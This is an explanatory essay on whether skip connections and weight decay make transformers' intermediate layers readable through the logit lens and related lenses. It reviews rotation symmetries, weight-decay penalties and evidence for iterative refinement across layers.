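# Do architecture and regularization choices make a neural network's intermediate computation readable?

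## What it means to read a network's middle layers

A neural network computes its output in a sequence of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. Engineers choose the form of the input and check the output against examples, but nobody assigns a meaning to the lists in between. Training adjusts them only for their effect on the output, so there is no obvious reason a person should be able to understand them.

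Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a partial exception. A researcher can take the numbers from the middle of such a network, decode them as if they were the final ones, and often get a sensible guess at the next word. One explanation, from 2020, is that this results from two routine engineering choices. The first is to include skip connections in the architecture, or wiring, of the network, which let each layer add to the previous state instead of replacing it. The second is to use weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every step of training. Weight decay is a form of regularization, a family of measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. If this explanation is right, readability is a by-product of choices that engineers could drop for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

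### The parts of a language model

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the model used in the 2020 explanation, was released by OpenAI in 2019 and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It is a *transformer*, the design that nearly all current language models use. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the largest version has 48 layers, 1,542 million adjustable weights and a working vector of 1,600 numbers, or dimensions.

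The first step is a lookup. An *embedding* matrix holds one row of 1,600 numbers for every token, and the model swaps each token of the text for its row, plus a vector that marks the position. Then come the 48 *blocks*, or layers. Each contains an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small conventional network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Around the block runs the *skip connection*, a path that carries the block's input forward unchanged. If hₗ is the state after layer l and Fₗ is what the next block computes from it, then

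hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

In a *plain network*, one without skip connections, the first term is missing and each layer replaces the state. With skip connections, the state at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and each token position has its own.

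*Normalization* rescales a vector to a standard size so that its numbers stay in a workable range. GPT-2 uses pre-norm, which normalizes the input to each part of a block but leaves the skip path unchanged. Post-norm designs normalize after the addition, which changes the stream itself. After the last block, GPT-2 normalizes once more and multiplies by the *unembedding* matrix, U, to produce one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. GPT-2's unembedding matrix is its embedding matrix with the rows and columns swapped. The first GPT, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), also used the same matrix for both steps.

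Training starts from random weights and repeatedly corrects them to raise the probability of the true next token. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns errors into corrections. The first GPT used Adam, an optimizer that sets the size of the correction for each weight separately. It also used *weight decay* with a strength of 0.01. Weight decay is closely related to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (L2 regularization). The GPT-2 paper doesn't include weight decay in its list of changes to the earlier recipe, so GPT-2 presumably used it too.

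### The logit lens

Normally the unembedding runs once, at the end. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, ran it after every layer and named the procedure the *logit lens*:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

The normalization and the matrix U both come from the model itself. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had used essentially the same technique some months before the post.

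Because of the skip connections, the model's output is softmax(U · norm(hₗ + S)), where S is the sum of everything the remaining blocks add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting S to zero. The logit lens therefore gives the prediction the model would output if all later blocks added nothing.

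One of nostalgebraist's test passages was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which describes a language "model with 175 billion parameters". At the position of "175", the model has to predict the next token. The lookup supplies the 1,600 numbers for "175". The blocks add to them, and their attention parts bring in the earlier words, so that the vector comes to reflect a number in a description of a model. If we stop partway through the network, normalize the vector, multiply by U and sort the 50,257 scores, the top token is "million". After the last layer, the top token is a comma. The correct answer, "billion", is not the top token at either point. The lens shows the course of the model's own computation, including its mistakes. At another position, after "an aut", an intermediate layer ranks "oreceptor" first and the final layers rank "oregressive" first.

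The passages share a broad pattern. The earliest layers sometimes decode to nonsense (results like "Garland" recurred). Next come tokens of the right part of speech or register, and then better candidates. By the middle of the network, the token that ends up first is usually near the top of the ranking, and the later layers mostly reorder a short list. One exception is a sentence that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top only in the last layers.

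To compare whole distributions, nostalgebraist used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P · log(P/Q). It is zero when the two agree and large when Q gives almost no probability to tokens that P favours. The divergence between each layer's decoded distribution and the final one shrank smoothly from layer to layer, except at the very start. The embedding decodes to the input token because the same matrix is used to embed tokens and to decode them. After one block, the decoded distribution already resembled the output, 47 layers away, more than it resembled the input.

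These observations come from a few passages displayed as heat maps, not from an average over a test set. Belrose and colleagues, who used large samples, agree that the plain lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. A successful reading establishes less than it may appear to. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a token ranked first at layer 10 may be overwritten later. Information that later layers depend on may also never appear as a top token. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore treats lens scores as evidence about what a state represents, and uses separate interventions on the state to test whether the model uses that information.

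### Direct, fitted and unit readability

"Readable" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A network has *direct readability* if its intermediate states make sense when decoded with its own unembedding, without fitting any extra parameters. The logit lens measures this. The standard is demanding because the unembedding was trained to decode only the last layer.

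*Fitted readability* is the weaker property that a state makes sense once someone has estimated a map for its layer. Belrose and colleagues use this property in the *tuned lens*, which learns a matrix Aₗ and an offset bₗ for each layer and decodes Aₗhₗ + bₗ in place of hₗ. They train the map to match the model's own final distribution rather than the true next word, which limits how much the map can learn that the model has not. The map is meant to correct for *basis drift*, a gradual change from layer to layer in the directions that represent the same content. The tuned lens works on some models where the plain lens yields little, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

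The *Jacobian lens* also estimates a matrix for each layer, but does so from derivatives. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) take the derivative of the final-layer state with respect to the state at layer l, which measures how a small change at layer l would affect the final state. They average this derivative over a thousand prompts, and over the current and all later positions in the text, to get Jₗ. The reading is softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ)). If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves hₗ unchanged, this is the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues report meaningful content in layers where the logit lens shows none, although roughly the first third of the network remains noisy.

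*Unit readability* means that single neurons, coordinates or features have meanings a person can state. All the lenses read the 1,600 numbers together, so a state can be decoded even if no single number in it has a meaning. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues attribute this in part to *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions.

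A training choice can change one of these properties and leave the others alone. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines why a few coordinates of the stream carry extreme values in real transformers. This is surprising because blocks read from and write to the stream through arbitrary matrices, so no coordinate should be special. The researchers trained variants of a 200-million-parameter model with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a block reads from the stream or writes to it. The variants performed essentially as well as the original, and the special coordinates vanished from the stream. (The researchers suspect Adam of creating them, since it treats each coordinate separately.) The paper reports no lens readings for these variants, but there is no evident reason for direct readability to suffer, because the rotations leave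 the skip path untouched and the lens can include the rotation that the final readout passes through. The rotations did remove a precondition of unit readability, which is that single coordinates differ from arbitrary directions.

### The explanation of 2020

Nostalgebraist approached the question of why the logit lens works by imagining a model on which it would fail. Suppose a network performs the same computation as GPT-2, but where GPT-2 holds the state hₗ, the new network holds Rₗhₗ, with a different arbitrary rotation Rₗ for each layer. Every block undoes the rotation it receives and applies the next, so no information is lost and the outputs are identical. The logit lens would compute softmax(U · norm(Rₗhₗ)), which is gibberish, but a tuned lens could still recover everything by learning the inverse of Rₗ. The rotations therefore remove direct readability but not fitted readability.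 This raises the question of why trained networks do not drift into such a state by themselves, since their task performance would be the same.

Nostalgebraist pointed to transformers' skip connections and to weight decay. Skip connections account for the shared coordinates. A block that writes nothing passes its input on intact, so leaving the coordinates alone is easy to learn, and this "tends to keep things in the same basis across different layers". Weight decay accounts for *layer-wise smoothness*, the property that the state changes little, and in a consistent direction, from one layer to the next. Because weight decay penalizes squared weights, several small changes incur a smaller penalty than one large change with the same total, and training should favour a network that alters its input a little at each layer.

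When nostalgebraist applied the lens to GPT-2, the input token disappeared after one block, and the lens gave output-like tokens or nonsense from there on. This contradicted an implication nostalgebraist had drawn from the story. If the state moves in small steps from the input token to the output token, and both ends use the same dictionary, the early layers should mostly decode to the input and the late layers to the output, with a gradual changeover in the middle.

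An addendum to the post softens this claim. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, objected to how the jump had been measured. KL divergence is not a distance, because it gives different values in the two directions, and the divergence from A to C can exceed the sum of those from A to B and from B to C. It therefore can't firmly establish that the state jumps away from the input and then moves smoothly to the output. The jump may also have looked so large because the decoded embedding puts nearly all its probability on one token, so any final distribution that favours other tokens diverges from it enormously. On nostalgebraist's plots that value went far beyond 30, where the colour scale stopped. Measured from the input instead, the jump was still there but much smaller, and never reached 30. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, and the first "plasma"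 in the example sentence survived strikingly well. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens for later copying, but noted that "G" and "PT" were not preserved when they first appeared in the GPT-3 abstract.

Another commenter thought the jump unsurprising, since the model first sees context in the first block. That seems right, but it explains why the first step would be big, while the weight-decay argument gave a reason for every step to be small. The addendum doesn't support a gradual changeover either. The failed prediction therefore counts mainly against the weight-decay half of the explanation. The skip-connection half fits the evidence better, because it is meant to explain why layers after the first share the output's coordinates, and in GPT-2 they largely do.

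Even there, nostalgebraist offers an argument but no test. GPT-2 has skip connections and was very probably trained with weight decay, and nostalgebraist did not vary either. It still has to be shown that each is a real cause, meaning that weakening it during training makes the middle layers harder to read. The two together may not be sufficient, since the plain lens fails on some models that have skip connections. They may not be necessary either, since a network without skip connections, or one trained without weight decay, might be just as readable for some other reason.

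## How skip connections hold layers to one coordinate system

A *symmetry* of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its outputs the same, like the layer-by-layer rotations in *interpreting GPT*. The half of the 2020 explanation about skip connections depends on how many of these rotations the connections rule out.

Below, "rotation" means any matrix R that preserves the length of every vector, which means its transpose undoes it (RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix). This definition includes reflections and reorderings of the coordinates.

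### Free rotations in a plain network

Take a plain network in which each block reads the state with a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function σ, and writes the next state with a matrix B:

hₗ₊₁ = Bₗ σ(Aₗhₗ)

For any rotation R, we can replace Bₗ with RBₗ and the next block's Aₗ₊₁ with Aₗ₊₁Rᵀ. The state between the two blocks becomes Rhₗ₊₁. The next block then computes Aₗ₊₁RᵀRhₗ₊₁, which equals Aₗ₊₁hₗ₊₁, so all later computation is unchanged. We can do the same between every pair of consecutive blocks, with a different rotation each time.

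These versions all have the same training loss. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) describes the loss as flat along the directions that turn one version into another, with no slope to push the weights and no curvature to pull them back. Weight decay doesn't favor any version either, because multiplying a matrix by a rotation leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged, a fact that *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses to compress language models.

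The substitution requires the state to sit between two matrices. In many plain networks, the state is instead the output of a nonlinearity, hₗ₊₁ = σ(Wₗhₗ), where σ acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1). But if we first rotate (−1, 1) by 90 degrees to (−1, −1), ReLU gives (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover (0, 1) from that. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of coordinates each common nonlinearity allows. ReLU allows reorderings of the coordinates combined with positive rescalings. GELU, the smoother relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, allows only reorderings.

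They checked this on a small image classifier without skip connections. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering with rescaling than after a random rotation. Reordering still defeats the logit lens, because each number is then multiplied by the wrong column of U. It does not harm unit readability, because each neuron keeps its meaning and only changes position.

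In a transformer, these nonlinearities sit inside the blocks, between reading and writing. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) identifies normalization as the only nonlinear step along the residual path. RMSNorm, which most recent models use, divides a vector by its overall size. A rotation R doesn't change that size, so rotating a vector h before or after normalization gives the same result: norm(Rh) = R · norm(h). This isn't true of a stretch along one axis. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a method for compressing language models, avoids this problem by moving the subtraction into the preceding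 write matrices and the learned scale factors into the following read matrices. The model's output stays the same. So if a transformer had no skip connections, the coordinates of every layer could be rotated freely.

### One rotation for the whole stream

Now put the skip connection back. Suppose the state after layer l is Rₗhₗ, and the next block writes in a new basis, Rₗ₊₁. The new state is

Rₗhₗ + Rₗ₊₁Fₗ(hₗ)

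The skip connection adds the old state, still in the old coordinates, to a block output written in the new ones. The sum equals Rₗ₊₁hₗ₊₁ only if the two rotations agree on the states that occur. Godfrey and colleagues reach the same conclusion for ReLU networks, where layers linked by skip connections must share one transformation. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) uses the residual addition to carry a single change of coordinates (a reordering with sign flips) through a whole transformer.

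One shared rotation remains free. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that an RMSNorm transformer computes the same function if the same R acts on the embedding, on every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and on the unembedding. The unembedding becomes URᵀ, and the logit lens returns

softmax(URᵀ · norm(Rhₗ)) = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

which is the original reading. If a model uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, the two rotated versions still match. So the remaining freedom does no harm to direct readability.

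Ashkboos and colleagues ran into the restriction when they tried to rotate the stream so that its most important directions came first, and then delete the others. The signals at different blocks were not aligned, so each block needed its own rotation. To allow this, they had to insert a matrix, Rₗ₊₁Rₗᵀ, into every skip path to convert the old state to the new coordinates. These matrices cannot merge with the existing weights, so they add computation at every layer. *ProcrustesGPT* modifies the skip path for the same reason. A standard transformer has no matrix there, although hyper-connections, a newer design with several parallel streams, put learned mixing weights in that position.

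The misalignment is compatible with a shared coordinate system. Ashkboos and colleagues computed the directions in which the states vary most. Those directions can differ between layer 10 and layer 30 even if every direction represents the same content in both, because the two layers may hold different content.

In *ARO*, a paper on optimizers, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) checked the symmetry numerically on a transformer with about a million random weights. One shared rotation left the predictions essentially unchanged, and replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm made very little difference. Giving each matrix its own random rotation clearly changed the predictions, though the size of that change indicates little about trained models because the weights were random. They also observe that the restriction to a shared rotation depends on how much the skip path contributes to the sum. If a block's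 output is far larger than the incoming state, the sum is almost equal to the output alone, and separate rotations again have almost no effect on the predictions.

### Rotations that a block writes itself

This argument has a gap, because a block could supply the missing difference itself by adding (Rₗ₊₁ − Rₗ)hₗ to its output. Jeong and colleagues show that a linear block can always do this, so skip connections alone remove none of a linear network's freedom to use different coordinates at different layers. The linear version of their test network, which has 16 layers and a state of 256 numbers, has about 980,000 free directions with or without skip connections. With ReLU in the blocks, a block can no longer produce the difference exactly, so the layers have to share their coordinates.

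They trained versions of this network to recognize handwritten digits. For each layer, they found the input direction its weights respond to most strongly. They measured how closely these directions match between neighbouring layers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.05. The network with skip connections and ReLU scored 0.96. Without the skip connections it scored 0.36, and with skip connections but no ReLU it scored 0.26.

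A separate run of the linear network suggests why. Its layers aligned almost perfectly after one pass through the data, then each turned in its own way, by 83 to 90 degrees from those early directions. When the researchers removed the free component from every weight update, the alignment largely held over the same period, so an optimizer (here Adam) does drift along free directions. They also rotated the layers of finished networks by up to 57 degrees. Accuracy in the ReLU network fell from 97.6% to 50.2%, while the linear network, with compensating changes at both ends, stayed at 91.5%. The drift and rotation results come from single runs on a small classifier, and they concern the weights, not what a lens would decode. They do support the mechanism, except that it requires a nonlinearity as well as a skip connection.

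A transformer block is better able to change basis than these small ones. GELU satisfies GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z exactly, so a pair of neurons in an MLP can pass a number on unchanged. In the largest GPT-2, 3,200 neurons, half of those in one MLP, could therefore apply any linear map to the normalized state. Because normalization removes the state's length, the block would still rotate the stream correctly only for states of one length. That may be good enough when states have roughly equal lengths. The architecture therefore makes a change of basis possible, but it would take many neurons.

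The penalty is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose the state h is a pair of numbers, each layer is linear, and weight decay penalizes the sum of each layer's squared weights. A plain layer computes Wh. To pass the state on unchanged, W must have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives a penalty of 2. To rotate the state by 90 degrees, W must have rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which also gives a penalty of 2.

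A residual layer computes h + Wh, so W = 0 passes the state on unchanged with zero weight penalty, measured as the sum of W's squared entries. To rotate a two-dimensional state by 90 degrees, W has to cancel the old state and write the new one. Its rows are then (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the penalty is 4. For a rotation by an angle θ, the penalty is 4(1 − cos θ).

| Turn | Cost in a plain layer | Cost in a residual layer |
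|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 |
| 10° | 2 | 0.06 |
| 90° | 2 | 4 |
| 180° | 2 | 8 |

In a plain linear layer with 1,600 dimensions, the squared weights sum to 1,600 for every rotation, including the identity. In a residual layer of the same size, they sum to zero for the identity and about 3,200 for a random rotation.

The two halves of the 2020 explanation are therefore connected, because weight decay favours a constant basis only in a network with skip connections. Without them, leaving the state unchanged incurs no smaller a penalty than rotating it. Weight decay also discourages sudden changes of basis much more than gradual ones. Making the same 90-degree rotation in nine turns of 10 degrees incurs a total penalty of 0.55, so weight decay still allows the basis drift that Belrose and colleagues measured in real models.

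Skip connections also affect which coordinates the layers start in, with or without weight decay. If the initial weights are small, a residual network begins close to the identity, so all its layers start in the coordinates of the embedding. The layers of a plain network start in unrelated bases because its initial matrices are random.

### Whose coordinates the layers share

Even with a constant basis, the unembedding might not be able to decode the middle layers. Imagine a model in which the embedding and the unembedding use only 800 of the stream's 1,600 dimensions. The first block copies the input information into the other 800, the next 46 blocks compute there, and the last block writes the answer back. Every skip connection is intact and no layer rotates the basis, yet the logit lens would return the input token for 47 layers. Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern in BLOOM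 and OPT-125M, where the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers.

Skip connections do encourage blocks to fill the stream with output-like content, through the error signal. By the chain rule, the signal at layer l is the signal at the next layer multiplied by I + ∂Fₗ/∂hₗ, where ∂Fₗ/∂hₗ is the block's derivative. Multiplying these factors over all the remaining layers gives a sum in which one term is the unaltered signal from the final state. Each block therefore receives a correction in the coordinates that the unembedding reads. In the digit classifiers of Jeong and colleagues, the leading directions of neighbouring layers' gradients agreed at 0.95 before the first weight update, against about 0.36 without skip connections. The other terms reward a block for writing whatever later blocks can use, which the unembedding may be unable to decode.

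## Whether layers refine one running estimate

A shared coordinate system makes it possible for the middle layers to hold an early estimate of the output, but doesn't guarantee that they do. *Iterative refinement* is the view that they do hold one, and that successive layers improve this single running estimate instead of building new representations. If this view is right, the logit lens can decode an estimate at every depth.

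The idea comes from image recognition. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber argued in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) that in classifiers with skip connections, called residual networks or ResNets, successive layers keep the same features and improve the estimates of them. Researchers had usually thought of an image classifier as a hierarchy, in which early layers detect edges and later ones respond to whole objects.

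### Removing layers

Some evidence comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). Veit, Wilber and Belongie trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then deleted single layers without retraining. Removing any one layer from a plain 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing one block from a 54-block ResNet hardly changed its accuracy, except for a modest loss at the blocks that reduce the image's resolution. With ten blocks removed, the ResNet's error was still only about 20%. When they swapped pairs of blocks, the error rose gradually as the blocks moved further from their original order.

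Refinement would explain this, since losing one of 54 small improvements should do little damage. Veit and colleagues explained it differently. Written out in full, the state after two blocks is

h₂ = h₀ + F₀(h₀) + F₁(h₀ + F₀(h₀))

so the input can pass through both blocks, through either one, or through neither. A network of n blocks has 2ⁿ such paths, and deleting a block leaves half of them intact. They compared the network to an ensemble, a committee of separate models whose outputs are combined. Most of the gradient in their 110-layer network came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

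Both accounts predict that deleting a layer does little harm, so these experiments can't show which is right. The difference may not matter much for the logit lens. Even if no layer corrects earlier ones, the sum of the layers' contributions so far could roughly predict the final output, just as a partial vote count roughly predicts the result.

### Blocks as downhill steps

*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) defines refinement precisely. Let loss(h) be the loss when the final classifier decodes the state h without any further blocks. For a language model, loss(hₗ) is the loss of the logit-lens reading at layer l. If the network has n blocks, loss(hₙ) is the ordinary training loss. Let gⱼ be the gradient of loss(h) at hⱼ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

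A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there plus the slope times the step. Applied to the last block, it gives

loss(hₙ) = loss(hₙ₋₁ + Fₙ₋₁(hₙ₋₁)) ≈ loss(hₙ₋₁) + Fₙ₋₁(hₙ₋₁) · gₙ₋₁

where the dot is the inner product of two vectors. We can expand loss(hₙ₋₁) around hₙ₋₂ in the same way, and continue down to layer l:

loss(hₙ) ≈ loss(hₗ) + Fₗ(hₗ) · gₗ + Fₗ₊₁(hₗ₊₁) · gₗ₊₁ + … + Fₙ₋₁(hₙ₋₁) · gₙ₋₁

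Training lowers the left-hand side, and one way to do that is to make the products negative. A product is negative when the block's output points downhill, at more than 90 degrees to the gradient. So, to first order, training pushes each block to act like a step of gradient descent on the state. The gradient depends on the correct answer, which the block doesn't have, so the block has to estimate the direction from the input.

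Each expansion drops terms that grow with the square of the block's output, so it is accurate only for small steps. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from the state to the point (1, 0), and the state is (0, 0). The loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, 0). If a block writes (0.1, 0.3), the dot product of its output with the gradient is −0.1, but the loss falls by only 0.05 because of the sideways movement. If it writes (0.1, 0.5), the dot product is still −0.1, but the loss rises to 0.53.

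Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with four ResNets. Two of them, the original ResNet-110 and a wider network with 12 blocks, have extra convolution layers on the main path between groups of blocks, while the other two, with 10 and 30 blocks, do not. In all four networks, the average cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative for every block, and most strongly negative in the later ones.

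The size of the steps varied more. In the networks with 10 and 30 blocks, the first blocks added vectors up to twice as long as the state they received, and later blocks added much shorter ones. Deleting the first blocks ruined accuracy, while deleting most of the later ones hardly changed it. Both effects were milder in the other two networks. The researchers' explanation is that some layer has to build new representations, and the first blocks do it if there are too few other layers on the main path. They therefore claim refinement mainly for the later blocks. The first-order argument also doesn't apply to a step twice as long as the state.

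They also attached the final classifier after each block in the last group, which amounts to a logit lens for images. Accuracy rose gradually from block to block. To find the source of the gains, they looked at borderline images, for which a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer between right and wrong. In the last five blocks of the ResNet-110, overall accuracy barely moved, but the next block corrected a large share of the borderline cases, while the loss rose somewhat on images the network already had right. This looks like refinement, at least in a part of the network where the state already has the form the classifier expects.

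### What a negative cosine shows

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but a cosine of that size is far larger than chance would produce. The paper treated the states of a whole text as one vector of 8,388,608 numbers, and for random vectors of that length only 5% of cosines fall below −0.0006.

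The squared cosine is the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient. For a cosine of 0.05 that share is 0.25%, so at least 99.75% of the squared length of a typical block's update is at right angles to the direction that lowers the loss fastest. No block could match the gradient exactly, because the gradient depends on the correct answer, which is not among the block's inputs. Still, much of the update could serve purposes other than improving the current estimate.

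The negative sign is also less informative than it seems, because any network built from small, useful blocks would produce it. If removing a small block would raise the network's final loss, then by the same Taylor expansion, the block's output must on average have a negative product with the gradient of that loss, whatever the block does. Even the imaginary model whose middle blocks work in dimensions the unembedding doesn't read could pass the test, although the logit lens would return only the input token at those blocks.

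This objection doesn't apply to the derivation, because the derivation uses the gradient of the early reading. Jastrzębski and colleagues also measured this version by attaching the classifier after each block in the last group, and the cosine was again negative. But a negative cosine shows only that the readings improve with depth, and those in the middle could still be nonsense. Training also constrains only the sum of the products, so a block can make the reading worse if later blocks make up for it.

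Training can also lead language models to store information that the lens can't decode. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that each state contributes to the prediction of the next token and also supplies the information that attention reads at later positions. Training adds up the gradients from both, so a block can lower the total loss by storing something that only helps predict a much later word.

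Researchers also cite the close similarity between neighbouring states as evidence of refinement, but skip connections produce similarity by themselves. Suppose each block adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to all the others, so that no block improves on what another has written. The states after 40 and 41 blocks still have a cosine similarity of √(40/41), or 0.99, because they share 40 contributions. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculate that, with such unrelated updates, a measure of how many distinct states a network passes through stays below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured scored 20 to 44% below the value for unrelated updates, largely because the updates of real blocks are correlated. Refinement would suggest such correlation, but high similarity between states is not enough to establish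 refinement.

### Whether blocks repeat one operation

An iterative method in the strict sense repeats one operation and settles on an answer. For example, one such method finds the square root of 2 by starting with x = 1 and repeatedly replacing x with the average of x and 2/x. The values are 1, 1.5, 1.417 and 1.414, and further steps don't change the result to three decimal places.

Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, asked whether ResNets learn anything like this. With suitable weights, each block can compare the current estimate with the input and correct part of the error. The researchers trained small networks on a simple problem of this kind, recovering two numbers from scaled copies of them, and applied the final readout to every layer. The early readings were meaningless in a plain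 network, whereas in ResNets they approached the right answer smoothly. This direct comparison of early readings with and without skip connections supports the 2020 explanation, though only on a toy problem. However, when the researchers applied the last block several more times, the estimate went past the right answer and kept going at about the same speed.

They then defined three indices and computed them for six copies of a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, which has three groups of 16 blocks.

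| Index | What the researchers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Pass the state after each block straight to the next group, and measure the error | Every group approaches its final error smoothly |
| Recurrence | Delete each block, and compare the damage with that of deleting the last block | Close to 1, the value for a repeated operation |
| Divergence | Apply the last block of each group up to 16 more times | No group is robust |

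The recurrence result may not support iteration, because deleting almost any block of this network does negligible damage. The index compares the sizes of these effects, so it would also be close to 1 for a committee whose members all do different things. The divergence result is harder to reconcile with an iterative method, which should tolerate extra steps.

To test whether more iteration would help, Lippl and colleagues made the blocks more alike by a method they call soft gradient coupling. Normally each block's weights follow their own gradient Δₜ. With coupling, they follow

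(1 − λ)Δₜ + λΔ

where Δ is the average gradient over all blocks in the group. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. At λ = 1, if the blocks start with equal weights, they all receive the same correction and remain copies of one another. Values in between pull the blocks towards a common operation without requiring it. More coupling generally made the networks converge faster and diverge less, although the trend didn't extend to λ = 1. It also raised the error rate, both on CIFAR-10 and on images of overlapping digits, a task that the researchers expected to benefit from repeated processing. A separate constraint, which limits how strongly a block's output can respond to changes in its input, nearly eliminated the divergence. This too raised the error in almost every case.

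Lippl and colleagues conclude that ResNets are better described as a series of operations that smoothly approach an answer than as iteration. This is reassuring for readability, because readings from early layers worked even in networks that don't iterate. The blocks' outputs must share a common format, but the blocks needn't all perform the same operation.

Jastrzębski and colleagues had obtained a more favourable result by applying the last block of a ResNet-110 for 20 extra steps, but they had to scale down its output to keep the state from growing out of control. Accuracy on borderline test images then rose from 43% to 53%. There were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images in a test set of 10,000, and the average test loss got worse. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains from running a range of layers repeatedly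 in trained language models, again with a mechanism to stabilize the state. Some layers can evidently be repeated, but in ordinary networks researchers have to add a way to keep the state stable.

### Stages of inference in language models

If a language model refines one estimate throughout, its layers should all do roughly the same kind of work. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions, and the middle layers were especially robust. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic in every model.

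From these and other measurements on five model families, they propose four stages. In the first, *detokenization*, attention is mainly on nearby tokens, and some attention heads join word pieces into whole words. In the second, *feature engineering*, the layers compute meanings from context. The third, *prediction ensembling*, begins around the middle of the network, as growing numbers of neurons raise the scores of particular tokens. In the last layers, during *residual sharpening*, other neurons lower the scores of unlikely tokens. The researchers caution that the boundaries are approximate and that a single layer can belong to several stages.

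The second stage fits the idea of a running estimate least well. Lad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's states to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but the logit lens still gave spread-out distributions at similar depths. These layers contain information that a trained classifier can recover but that the unembedding doesn't yet turn into a confident guess at the next token. They may well be refining something other than the output.

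The lens often returns a definite token in the earliest layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report that the top-ranked tokens in these layers are mostly very common ones, which they call statistical guesses, and that later layers replace them with tokens that suit the context. A common word is a reasonable first estimate when no context is available, but decoding it reveals almost nothing about how the model is processing the specific text.

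The case for refinement is much better in the second half of the network. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied the large open model Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on a handful of school mathematics problems. Skipping layers in the first half at earlier positions in the text changed the predictions at later positions, but skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference to them, except at the very top. The later layers still mattered for the current token. Around the midpoint, the logit-lens reading also began to move quickly towards the final distribution.

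Csordás and colleagues also compared the direction of each layer's update with that of the state it was added to. In the second half of the network, updates mostly reinforced what was already in the state. In much of the first half, they pointed the other way, which the researchers interpret as erasing information. If so, those layers are hard to describe as refining an existing estimate, though the researchers note that superposition makes these comparisons of direction difficult to interpret.

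*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) treats refinement and specialized circuits as compatible. It cites self-repair, in which later layers correct the errors of earlier ones, as evidence of refinement. But a network that refines an estimate until it is good enough should need fewer layers for easy problems than for hard ones. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in math problems of varying difficulty or in questions that require several steps.

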